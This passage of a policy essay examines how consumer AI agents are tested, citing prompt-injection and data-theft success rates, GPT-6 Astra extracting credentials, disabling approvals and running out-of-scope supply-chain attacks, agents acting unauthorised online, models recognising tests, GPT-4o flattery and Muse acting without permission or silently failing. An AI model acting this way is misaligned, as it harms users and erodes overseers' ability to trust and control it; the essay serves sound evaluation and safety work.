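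Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to plant text. The attackers could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they wanted, whereas a real fraudster would have to guess what is in the mailbox. But attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout, so more effort would have produced more successes. Attacks that beat the strongest model also worked on the others between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, which helps a fraudster who doesn't know which model an agent uses.

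Gray Swan held rounds of the competition in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues write that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks carried over from the competition succeed against the newest Gemini models and some Claude models. They conclude that human attackers may be reaching their limit, but their own results show that automated attackers have not reached theirs.

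### Doing more than the user asked

Testing whether an agent stays within its task does not require an attacker. The tester gives the agent a legitimate job and access to a shortcut the user has not authorised, such as a password in an open file. The agent fails if it takes the shortcut.

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 simulated versions of its staff's coding tasks and had the results checked for serious misbehaviour. Socket, which sells software security, reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it scheduled an automatic job after enabling every available action and turning off approval for each one. Although Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol, it searched for credentials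 more often.

OpenAI also hid a second answer, as bait, in the software that ran some difficult hacking exercises. Sol went for it most of the time and Astra never did. But Astra often reasoned in writing about how it would be graded, so it may have recognised the trap.

AISI's results were much less reassuring. It tested Astra before the public release, in a simulation with no connection to live systems, and switched off the OpenAI classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. The model had a security task with a defined scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside that scope. Such attacks put harmful code into programs other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote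 the instructions to make the scope explicit, Astra still did so occasionally.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This may be the most relevant finding for household agents, because people send replies like "just sort it out", and a Dot or a Muse has to decide what such a reply permits.

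OpenAI claims that Astra stays within scope better than Sol, while AISI found the opposite, and they could both be right. OpenAI's 34 flags came from ordinary coding work, at a rate of about 6 in 10,000 tasks. AISI used hacking tasks, which made an attack an obvious next step, and removed a safeguard that customers can't remove. AISI considers the main limit on its results to be the model's ability to spot a simulation. Still, a developer that ran only one of these tests would have ranked the two models wrongly for the other setting.

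AISI's own safeguards have also failed. An AISI incident report describes a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent acted without authorisation on the live internet, against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A realistic test of an agent that exceeds its authorisation can do real damage unless the tester blocks its access to systems outside the test.

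### Asking before a step that cannot be undone

To test confirmations, testers give the agent tasks that require a payment, a deletion or an email, and count how often it asks before acting. OpenAI calls this share "confirmation recall" in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. It reports 91.0 per cent across all relevant actions, although it says faults in the test lowered the figure. The share was higher for the most serious actions, at 100 per cent for financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9 per cent for high-stakes messages.

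OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might have shared private data by mistake, and it passed them all. An agent that leaked data on one such task in ten would still pass all eight about 43 per cent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

An agent that asks about everything can have perfect recall, so a useful test would also count needless questions. It would also check what the approval prompt shows, since "Pay the plumber $240?" doesn't reveal that the account number has changed. OpenAI's workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which 3 per cent of cases went wrong, come closer to such a test because they score the outcome. The scheduled job that Astra set up with approvals turned off shows another gap, since an agent can ask properly in every conversation and then create a task that runs without approval.

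### What the model could do for an attacker

Tests of dangerous capability measure the most a model could do to help a skilled or determined criminal. Testers give the model good tools and remove its safeguards, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to.

OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks is Critical, which it applies to a model that can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that part of the evidence came from expert-led testing, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

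AISI published a harder test on 1 December 2026. It asked models to take over the research department's systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

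Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, that one important Windows protection was off, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but told organisations to redo their risk assessments.

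By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests. If so, OpenAI could have used the findings before the release, but its customers could not. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected models to take much longer to beat its tests.

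OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the agent as High and switched on the matching safeguards. The tests included a version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI describes the results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better prompts or tools might reveal more.

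Such tests are harder to interpret when the agent has a browser. A model that looks up the answer to a biology question scores well without showing that it could have worked the answer out, which inflates the result for some purposes. But the answer is just as useful to a criminal whether the agent found it or reasoned its way to it, so a test without the browser can understate what the product offers.

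These tests measure a model's ability, but a mass product also needs a test of the safeguards that restrict access to that ability. OpenAI attacks Astra over many turns with programs that adjust to its replies, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Even this test leaves out the classifiers applied to customers' use. AISI's results on Zero Energy therefore give a bank reason to improve its defences, but they don't show how easily a customer with a $20 subscription could get the same help.

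### The missing card for GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for complex tasks. Only Thinking had its own system card. Two researchers argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, including some biological research. As far as they knew, OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluation.

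They had noticed the gap by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version, and Pro did much better. When they looked for official results to compare with theirs, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, had no card either.

Then they published a correction. Other people had raised the same issue about o3-pro in 2025, and Pro was probably not a separate model. It seems to be the Thinking model with extra computation, used to make several attempts at a problem in parallel and select the best. OpenAI had said this about earlier versions. It referred users of o3-pro to the o3 card, and in the GPT-5 card it called the Thinking model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro and said it had not repeated the tests.

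There is a good argument for this practice. A customer can build something close to Pro by asking the Thinking model the same question many times and having a model choose the best reply. If the Thinking model is safe only as long as nobody does that, OpenAI shouldn't be selling it. So a proper test of the Thinking model should also cover Pro.

Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had already objected to this reasoning over o3-pro. He pointed out that developers call the document a system card because the model isn't the only thing that matters. If OpenAI had decided that a full assessment wasn't worth the time, he wanted it to say so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wanted the charts to include o3-pro's own results, since they would presumably differ from o3's.

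How well tests of the base model predict the product's behaviour depends on what they measure. Allowing more attempts probably won't much change a model's general willingness to refuse a request for fraud, but it can change the model's ability a lot. A model that solves a dangerous problem in one attempt out of ten will solve it about 57 per cent of the time if it gets eight attempts and has a reliable way to pick the right one. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

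OpenAI's conduct supports this distinction. It tested GPT-5 Pro separately in biology because the Thinking model was already close to the High level and extra computation might have raised Pro to that level. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI said that it tests Pro separately where the difference could matter. Both sides therefore accept that some Pro versions need their own tests, which puts them closer than the original complaint suggested. But OpenAI decides which versions to test, and for GPT-5.4 Pro the public had no results from which to judge that decision.

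The researchers still recommended that outsiders run quick risk assessments of such releases, though they thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI screens requests about weapons whichever version a customer uses. That screening is a safeguard in the product, so their reasoning also supports testing the whole system.

### Testing the product: ChatGPT agent

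An agent differs from its model much more than Pro differs from Thinking. Pro adds computation, while a Dot adds a mailbox, a wallet, a memory and rules about when to ask. Testing only the model can therefore understate the product's safety if a classifier blocks an instruction the model would have obeyed, or overstate it if a planted instruction remains in the agent's notes.

The ChatGPT agent card, one of only four agent-specific cards among the thirty products in the 2025 Index, shows what testing a product can involve. OpenAI first listed what might go wrong with each thing the agent could do that a chatbot could not. It then tested planted instructions in both of the agent's browsers, one that reads pages as text and one that works from images of the screen.

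| What the agent had to resist | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions on invented web pages, text browser | 99.5% | not tested |
| Planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent would first have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% |

The 99.5 per cent came from synthetic examples that OpenAI generated, while the lower figures came from scenarios that attackers found during red-teaming. The theft of bank statements in the plumber example belongs in the last row, where the agent failed a third of the time and did worse than its predecessor. Somebody deciding whether to connect a mailbox would want that failure rate far more than the 99.5 per cent.

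Even these results cover only the model's behaviour. OpenAI states that they don't measure the full set of protections, which also included automatic monitors, confirmations and limits on network access. So the card shows how often the model would have started to hand over the statements, but not how often a thief would have received them.

Measuring that would require testing the whole product. The tester would open an ordinary account with an invented mailbox and a wallet holding a small sum, and leave every safeguard on. Attackers would send emails to the mailbox over several days, so that anything the agent saved on Monday could affect it on Thursday. An attack would succeed only if the statements arrived at the attackers' address, or if money moved without the tester's approval. The tester would separately record attacks that the model obeyed but another safeguard stopped, because a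 later update could remove that safeguard.

Two bug bounties already come close to this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bounty by Gray Swan, aimed at planted instructions and at production agent harnesses instead of bare models. Reflection, which is partly funding it, calls it the largest and most realistic exercise of its kind. Meta's bounty for Muse also covers the finished product. But both pay for individual flaws, and neither gives a failure rate unless the organisers also count unsuccessful attacks.

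### What should stop a release

A test can stop a release only if someone decides beforehand what counts as failing. OpenAI has done this for dangerous capabilities by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model at the High or Critical level. In tests with planted text, a pass mark such as 99 per cent would be easy to game, because the score depends so much on the attacker. A better rule would specify an outcome that must not happen and how much effort testers must put into causing it.

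ChatGPT agent would have had mixed results under rules like these. In OpenAI's tests, it asked before every financial transaction, but it refused bank transfers less often than Operator had. OpenAI would also have had to fix the seven universal exploits and retest before launch, which might have delayed the release by a few weeks. Even passing every test would leave some risk in a product with millions of users, because a test of a few hundred cases may miss rare failures.

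In the table, "existing" means that at least one developer or public body already does it, and "proposal" means that it follows from the weaknesses described above.

| Risk | Test | Who should run it | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for harm | Existing: malicious tasks, scored on the agent's actions. Proposal: harmful jobs split over several days | Existing: the developer. Proposal: an outside tester, on the consumer version | Proposal: the agent completes a serious fraud, or refuses less often than the product before it |
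| Planted text hijacks the agent | Existing: adaptive attacks on the model, and bounties on finished agents. Proposal: a fixed number of attacks on the whole product, with memory on | Existing: the developer and paid outsiders | Proposal: any repeatable attack that sends out private data or moves money without approval |
| The agent exceeds its task | Existing: simulated jobs with unauthorised shortcuts | Existing: the developer, and AISI for some models | Existing: OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this. Proposal: a limit published in advance |
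| The agent takes an irreversible step without asking | Existing: confirmation recall. Proposal: include scheduled jobs, and check that prompts show the details that matter | Existing: the developer. Proposal: ordinary users as test subjects | Proposal: one missed confirmation for a payment, a permanent deletion or a change of permissions |
| The model helps with cyberattacks | Existing: expert testing and simulated networks, with safeguards off. Proposal: the same attempts on the public version | Existing: the developer and AISI | Existing, at OpenAI: High or Critical ability without sufficient safeguards |
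| The model helps with biological weapons | Existing: expert tasks, with refusals trained out. Proposal: always include the version with the most computation | Existing: the developer. Proposal: outside specialists for every such release | Existing, at OpenAI: High ability without sufficient safeguards |
| An update changes the agent | Proposal: repeat the tests of planted text, scope and confirmation after a new model, tool or permission | Proposal: the developer, with outside spot checks | Proposal: a clearly worse result than the version already on sale |

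## Whether test results hold once the product is in use

An agent that passes every test in the table has done well in one version, on tasks its testers thought of. After release, customers give it other tasks and connect it to other accounts, criminals try to exploit it, and the developer keeps changing it. The model may also have behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

### How real use departs from a test

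Testers usually choose hard cases, and scores on these can be a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked this for several models that OpenAI had released in ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They looked at 13 changes between one model and the next in which some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts predicted the direction of 7 of them, about as well as tossing a coin. The prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, so artificial wording doesn't explain the result.

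Developers can't write tests for failures they haven't imagined. GPT-5.1, for example, started using its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures will inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much the developer tests it first.

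Customers also combine permissions in ways no tester tried. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that each person decides how much access the agent gets. Users grant that access one app at a time, but the agent can use all the apps together. Meta (2026) also advertises that Muse makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person mentioned only once. A home address given while ordering groceries could therefore turn up in a reply to a stranger who wants to buy the user's bicycle. Separate tests of the grocery and marketplace connectors would miss this leak because each connector would work properly on its own.

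Criminals don't attack a product until it launches and there are real accounts to steal, so testing before launch covers only attacks by people the developer hires or invites. In 2026, criminals hijacked 20,225 Instagram accounts through an AI support system that Meta had built for people who were locked out, according to the trade site Enterprise Security Tech. The attackers asked for a password reset and gave their own email address, and the system failed to check that the address belonged to the account.

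A good test result can also stop holding when the product changes. One of Muse's services trusted any request that carried a certain label, because only a program on the same machine could add it. Meta then moved the service behind a second layer of software, and requests from outside began to carry the label too. A researcher used this flaw to read conversations and access tokens (digital keys to connected services) on machines where Meta staff were testing Muse. Meta shut the service down, fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $300,000, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. The security check was sound before the move, so it would have passed a test done then.

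A model's behaviour can also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use in ChatGPT than between that model and the next. They can't say how much of this variation came from users and how much from OpenAI, which kept adjusting the models' standing instructions. Either way, a rate measured in launch week may be wrong a month later.

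### Models that recognise a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer in testing than it is in use. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, for example if the model takes a reckless step at a simulated bank because it has worked out that the bank isn't real.

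*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in twelve models. The research team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether someone needed the output for a real task or wanted to measure the model. The team chose each model's questions to bring out its best performance.

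Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling tests from real use. Given one record of each, it would rate the test record as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 76 per cent. In all three families of commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest model scored highest, so the problem is probably growing.

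These figures measure what a model can do when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. They assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. The records of real use came from public collections, mostly coding sessions and chats, and may not resemble a company's traffic.

OpenAI, which does have the actual traffic, found a far wider gap. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own past work into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the runs from every kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The cues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

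Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour, though a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. In 26.8 per cent of runs of OpenAI's tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

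A household agent might detect that it is being tested if the mailbox holds only nine emails, all from the same week, and one contains a bill and a suspicious link. Real mailboxes hold years of newsletters and unfinished arguments. To find out how the agent handles a plumber's bill in real use, testers have to include some of that clutter.

### Replaying real conversations

To make its tests reflect real use, OpenAI published a method in December 2025 called production evaluations, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in a real conversation. Williams and colleagues have since adapted it to forecast how often a model will misbehave.

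1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After the release, count again in real traffic and compare.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, so the method largely removes the cues that reveal an ordinary test. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it had improved the method after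 the model came out.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. Averaged over 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. The largest error was for the calculator trick, where the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and users got 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real product. They suspect the main cause was generating the replay's replies through a different system from the one customers use, and say they have since dealt with this. A harder problem remains for agents, because what a tool returns depends on things outside the conversation, such as the contents of a mailbox.

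Replaying an agent's work must not repeat real actions, such as paying a plumber, so the team used another model to simulate what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, giving the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it stood that day and examples of past tool results. A third model was shown a real and a simulated version side by side and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 49.5 per cent of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. When the simulating model did not have the extra material, that figure fell to 11.6 per cent.

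Replaying past conversations on a new model is the most promising method so far for testing an update to an agent already on sale. OpenAI could replay last month's requests to Dots on a new model before customers get it. But a new ability has no past conversations to replay, as with the Dots wallet at launch, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on the method when a model gains new abilities. The method also misses rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

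Outsiders can do a rougher version with public data. When the team used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's recent data. No similar public collection exists for agents that read people's mail, and few people would want to contribute to one.

### What Meta knew before it released Muse

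Before 8 September 2026, Meta had no public users to learn from, but its employees, hired attackers and private bug bounty participants found serious faults. The researcher who got into the staff's test machines did so about four months before the launch.

The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* describes a meeting in August about Instinct, a 14-person startup with a popular agent. According to three people who knew about the meeting, Zuckerberg said Muse, Meta's agent, was ready to release despite the risks. Two of them said the executives present knew of a recent test in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta disputes that pressure from Instinct led to the release, and points out that it had delayed Muse for months.

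On 27 August, Meta's engineers began rushing to fix flaws in the virtual machines that keep each Muse separate. Such a flaw could let an agent or a malicious user break out of one machine and reach the computer running it, or other users' machines. At least one could have exposed sensitive internal databases at Meta, according to internal documents and an unnamed source at the company quoted in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). Several flaws were in Linux software that Meta had not written, and at least one was related to an exploit that came to light only in July, so a security test in June would have missed it.

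The source called some of the fixes "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account, and Koebler notes that companies often make a security push before a big launch. Three Meta executives confirmed the push itself in an internal post on 18 September, writing that it had taken a "handful of weeks and weekends". Since Muse came out less than two weeks after the work began, some of the work probably continued while the public was using the product.

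### Muse after launch

Employees were still reporting faults in launch week, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. Besides the case in which Muse exposed private iCloud photos, there was one in which an employee asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them, and sometimes switched its monitoring off for no apparent reason. This kind of fault is hard for customers to notice, because they get no messages whether the agent has stopped looking or has found no tickets.

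Other employees were delighted with Muse. One had relied on it so much for travel arrangements that they called it "the third participant" on their honeymoon. The same product could organise a three-week trip to Indonesia but fail to keep a web page open, which is a reason to distrust any single score for reliability.

On 25 September, The Information reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files stored there. An outside researcher had found it through the bug bounty, and Meta initially rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of five severity levels. The Straits Times reported in *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* that Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse as a result. A warning may make people more careful about what they connect, but they still depend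 on Meta to fix flaws in the virtual machine.

This may be the same flaw that earned the $300,000 reward, since both gave an outsider access to virtual machines. If so, Meta had known about it since the spring and fixed it before launch, so the September news was less alarming than it looked. Meta has not publicly connected the two.

Security researcher Patrick Wardle found a different flaw after the launch that let other apps on a user's computer, or commands typed into its terminal, take control of that user's Muse, according to Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*. A new app might therefore have been able to use everything Muse could reach, even if the user had carefully limited what the app itself could do.

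By 2 November, the bounty had paid out about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 reports, according to eWEEK. In one attack, a web page imitated the messages Muse receives from its own browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now catch the original attack and 100 variations, but that is still a fixed list of attacks. Meta published no independent check of the improvement and no figure for how many harmless pages the classifiers now block by mistake.

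The internal posts that Reuters reviewed in November describe a different kind of fault, in which staff received messages about childcare they had not asked for and products they had not ordered, as well as the two bank balances that interrupted the fishing forecast. Muse offered to write to a seller about a coffee table, then told the employee it had used details of a delivery that did not seem to be his. In addition to the non-refundable Airbnb booking, Muse signed one employee's dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió* (2026).

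According to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, Meta told Ars Technica that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, with features and behaviour that customers don't get. Meta also called the cases isolated incidents and said many of the messages were inventions that it had already dealt with.

The explanation of the messages is plausible. In early November a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that instructions pushing Muse to write to users between sessions seemed to make it invent things to write about. These tended to involve uncomfortable subjects such as money and safety, and included bitcoin balances. A model that has to start a conversation without a real subject might well make up a bank balance, and it can easily generate a figure as precise as $2,722.58.

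Reuters could not establish whether Muse was showing people other users' real data or making it up. Meta is better placed to find out because it could check whether any customer's account held those sums on those days, but it has not published such a check. Its assurance that the problem is fixed also calls for some caution. According to The Straits Times, a member of the same team described a similar user complaint in late September as a temporary glitch, resolved the same day, but the employee's post about the bank balances dates from November.

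The point about different versions is fair, since a fault in an experimental feature may never reach a customer. But it also weakens Meta's own evidence, because if staff use a different Muse from the public, their months of trials before the launch tested a different product. It also doesn't explain the Signal result, which outsiders reproduced.

### Which faults needed a public release to appear

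| Fault in Muse | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could read conversations and tokens on test machines | An outside researcher | About four months before launch |
| Changed a password without permission | Meta's own tests | Before launch |
| Possible escape from the virtual machine | Meta's engineers | Weeks before launch |
| Exposed iCloud photos; monitoring switched itself off | Employees | Reported in launch week |
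| Other programs could control the agent | Patrick Wardle | After launch |
| Read Signal messages through notifications | An employee; Signal, AI Now and Reuters reproduced it | After launch |
| Sent a home address to marketplace buyers | A customer | After launch |
| Sent messages apparently meant for others | Employees and at least one customer | After launch |

Muse gives limited support to the strongest argument for releasing early, which is that only wide use reveals certain faults. Meta knew about the first three faults before the public had the product. Wardle and the Signal testers needed a copy of Muse, but Meta could have given copies to a few hundred invited researchers without releasing it to millions of customers. The home address and the strange messages are the best remaining candidates for faults that only wide use revealed, but employees reported most of the messages that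 Reuters saw.

A longer trial among staff might therefore have caught more. But Meta may have introduced the instructions behind the strange messages after the launch, in which case no earlier trial could have found them. Meta could settle this by publishing the dates of each change and of the first complaint about it. Without those dates, the Muse release shows that faults appear in use, but not that a mass release was the only way to find them.

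### What the developer can take back

Faults that appear in use matter less if the developer can reverse them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised poor ideas, and encouraged people who were angry or about to act impulsively. OpenAI started restoring the previous version three days after the release and finished about a day later.

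The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the old model and the fault was easy to see. People posted the silliest replies online within hours. Most of the damage was also just text on a screen. If someone had quit a job on the model's advice, restoring the old model could not undo that, but a person had to act on the advice first.

An agent may already have acted by the time a fault is fixed. Meta can remove the fault that signed up the dog for expensive insurance, but the employee still has to cancel the policy and ask for the money back. The insurer may refuse, and there is no one to ask for a refund on the non-refundable flat. Muse can pay with a single-use card number, which stops a dishonest shop from charging the card again but does nothing about the first charge.

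Leaked information is even harder to recover. Once a buyer has read a home address, no update to Muse can undo the disclosure. The owner of a hijacked Instagram account can get it back with a new password, but has no way of knowing which private messages the thief read or copied.

Some actions lie in between, and design can make them safer. The harness can keep deleted files in a bin for thirty days before erasing them, and can hold an email for ten minutes in case the user objects. A payment to a new account could wait until the next morning. Each delay gives the user, or the developer's monitoring, a chance to stop a mistake while it is still easy to fix. But an agent with a ten-minute delay is no use for buying concert tickets, so the developer would need exceptions, and a fraudster would try to make the false bill look like an exception.

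### What a staged release needs

In a staged release, a developer gives the product to a small group first and admits more people as results come in. Muse's first public stage covered the whole United States, and Sensor Tower estimated 2.8 million downloads within two weeks. A smaller stage limits how many people an unknown fault can hurt, provided the developer finds the fault before the next stage.

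A rare fault can take months to find through user complaints. Suppose an agent sends a private detail to the wrong person once in 10,000 tasks, and one affected user in twenty notices and complains. The developer will get about one complaint for every 200,000 tasks, and needs about 600,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one. A thousand users who each run five tasks a day would take four months to reach that number.

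Developers can find faults sooner by looking for them. Sheahan describes using a model to read real conversations and infer from users' reactions when something has gone wrong. A complaint such as "I never shared my bank account with you" is easy to spot, but users can't react to a leak they don't know about, such as a bank statement sent to a fraudster. To catch leaks, the developer has to check what the agent sent and to whom. The choice of signal also matters. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it tried the model on a small group of users, and they liked it. That trial was effectively a staged release, and it failed because it measured approval, which flattery increases.

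The developer also has to decide in advance what would make it stop expanding the release. Someone who sets the limit after seeing the results, while a competitor gains users every day, will be tempted to find the results acceptable. For common, minor faults, the developer could use forecasts like OpenAI's to publish an expected rate before release, then stop expanding if the real rate is more than, say, five times higher. The calculator trick in GPT-5.4 would have exceeded that limit by a wide margin. If an agent sends money or discloses private data without permission, one confirmed case should be enough to halt the expansion until the developer has explained it.

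Stopping new sign-ups doesn't protect people who already have the agent, so the developer also needs a way to withdraw access. Meta says users can disconnect an app from Muse at any time, which helps those who know there is a problem. When the developer learns of the problem first, it needs to be able to switch off a single ability, such as sending email, for everyone, and to cancel scheduled tasks that would otherwise run unattended overnight.

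The developer must also cancel the access tokens, because a thief who has copied one may be able to keep using it after the agent is fixed, until the token expires or the connected service rejects it. Meta has not disclosed whether it canceled the tokens exposed on its test machines, or what they gave access to. Old permissions can also remain active on the user's own computer, as they do under Apple's new Mac controls.

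Permissions that expire automatically avoid part of this problem because nobody has to remember to withdraw them. Muse already offers expiring permissions as an option, but it also lets lower-risk tasks continue without a new request once the user has authorised them, according to Axios. If expiry were the default during the first months of a release, a user who granted access for one holiday booking would no longer be exposed when a researcher later found another flaw.

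## How the number of users changes the risk

A fault that most users never meet can still occur hundreds of times a day in a product with a mass audience. If failures happen independently of each other, the expected number is a simple product:

failures per day = users × tasks per user per day × failure rate

Suppose an agent has 100 million users who each give it five tasks a day, and it sends money to the wrong account once in every million tasks. That would be 500 wrong payments in 500 million tasks each day, or about 182,500 wrong payments a year. All three starting numbers are invented, and 100 million is well above the number of people known to use a full agent.

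Each user gives the agent 1,825 tasks a year, so each has about a 1 in 550 chance of a wrong payment that year. Most users would call the agent reliable, but the banks would have to handle 500 new cases every day.

### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose the developer runs n independent tests of the agent before release and sees no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention sets the upper limit on p at the value where this chance falls to 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is about 3/n.

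| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at 500 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 15 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 1,500 |
| 1.5 billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 |

These figures are limits, not predictions, and an agent that passes 10,000 tests may never fail. But an agent that fails once in a million tasks would also pass all 10,000 about 99 per cent of the time. The tests therefore can't distinguish an agent that makes no wrong payments from one that makes 500 a day across 100 million users. To show that an agent will make fewer than one wrong payment a day, the developer would need to run about 1.5 billion tests without a failure, which is as many tasks as those users would give the agent in three days.

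Testers need far fewer tests if they know where the danger is. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account only when an invoice shows two account numbers, and one task in 10,000 involves such an invoice. If 300 tests with these invoices produce no failures, testers can put the failure rate on them at no more than 1 per cent, and the overall rate at no more than one in a million. They would need three million failure-free tests on randomly chosen tasks to get the same assurance. But this method depends on the estimate of one in 10,000, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought of.

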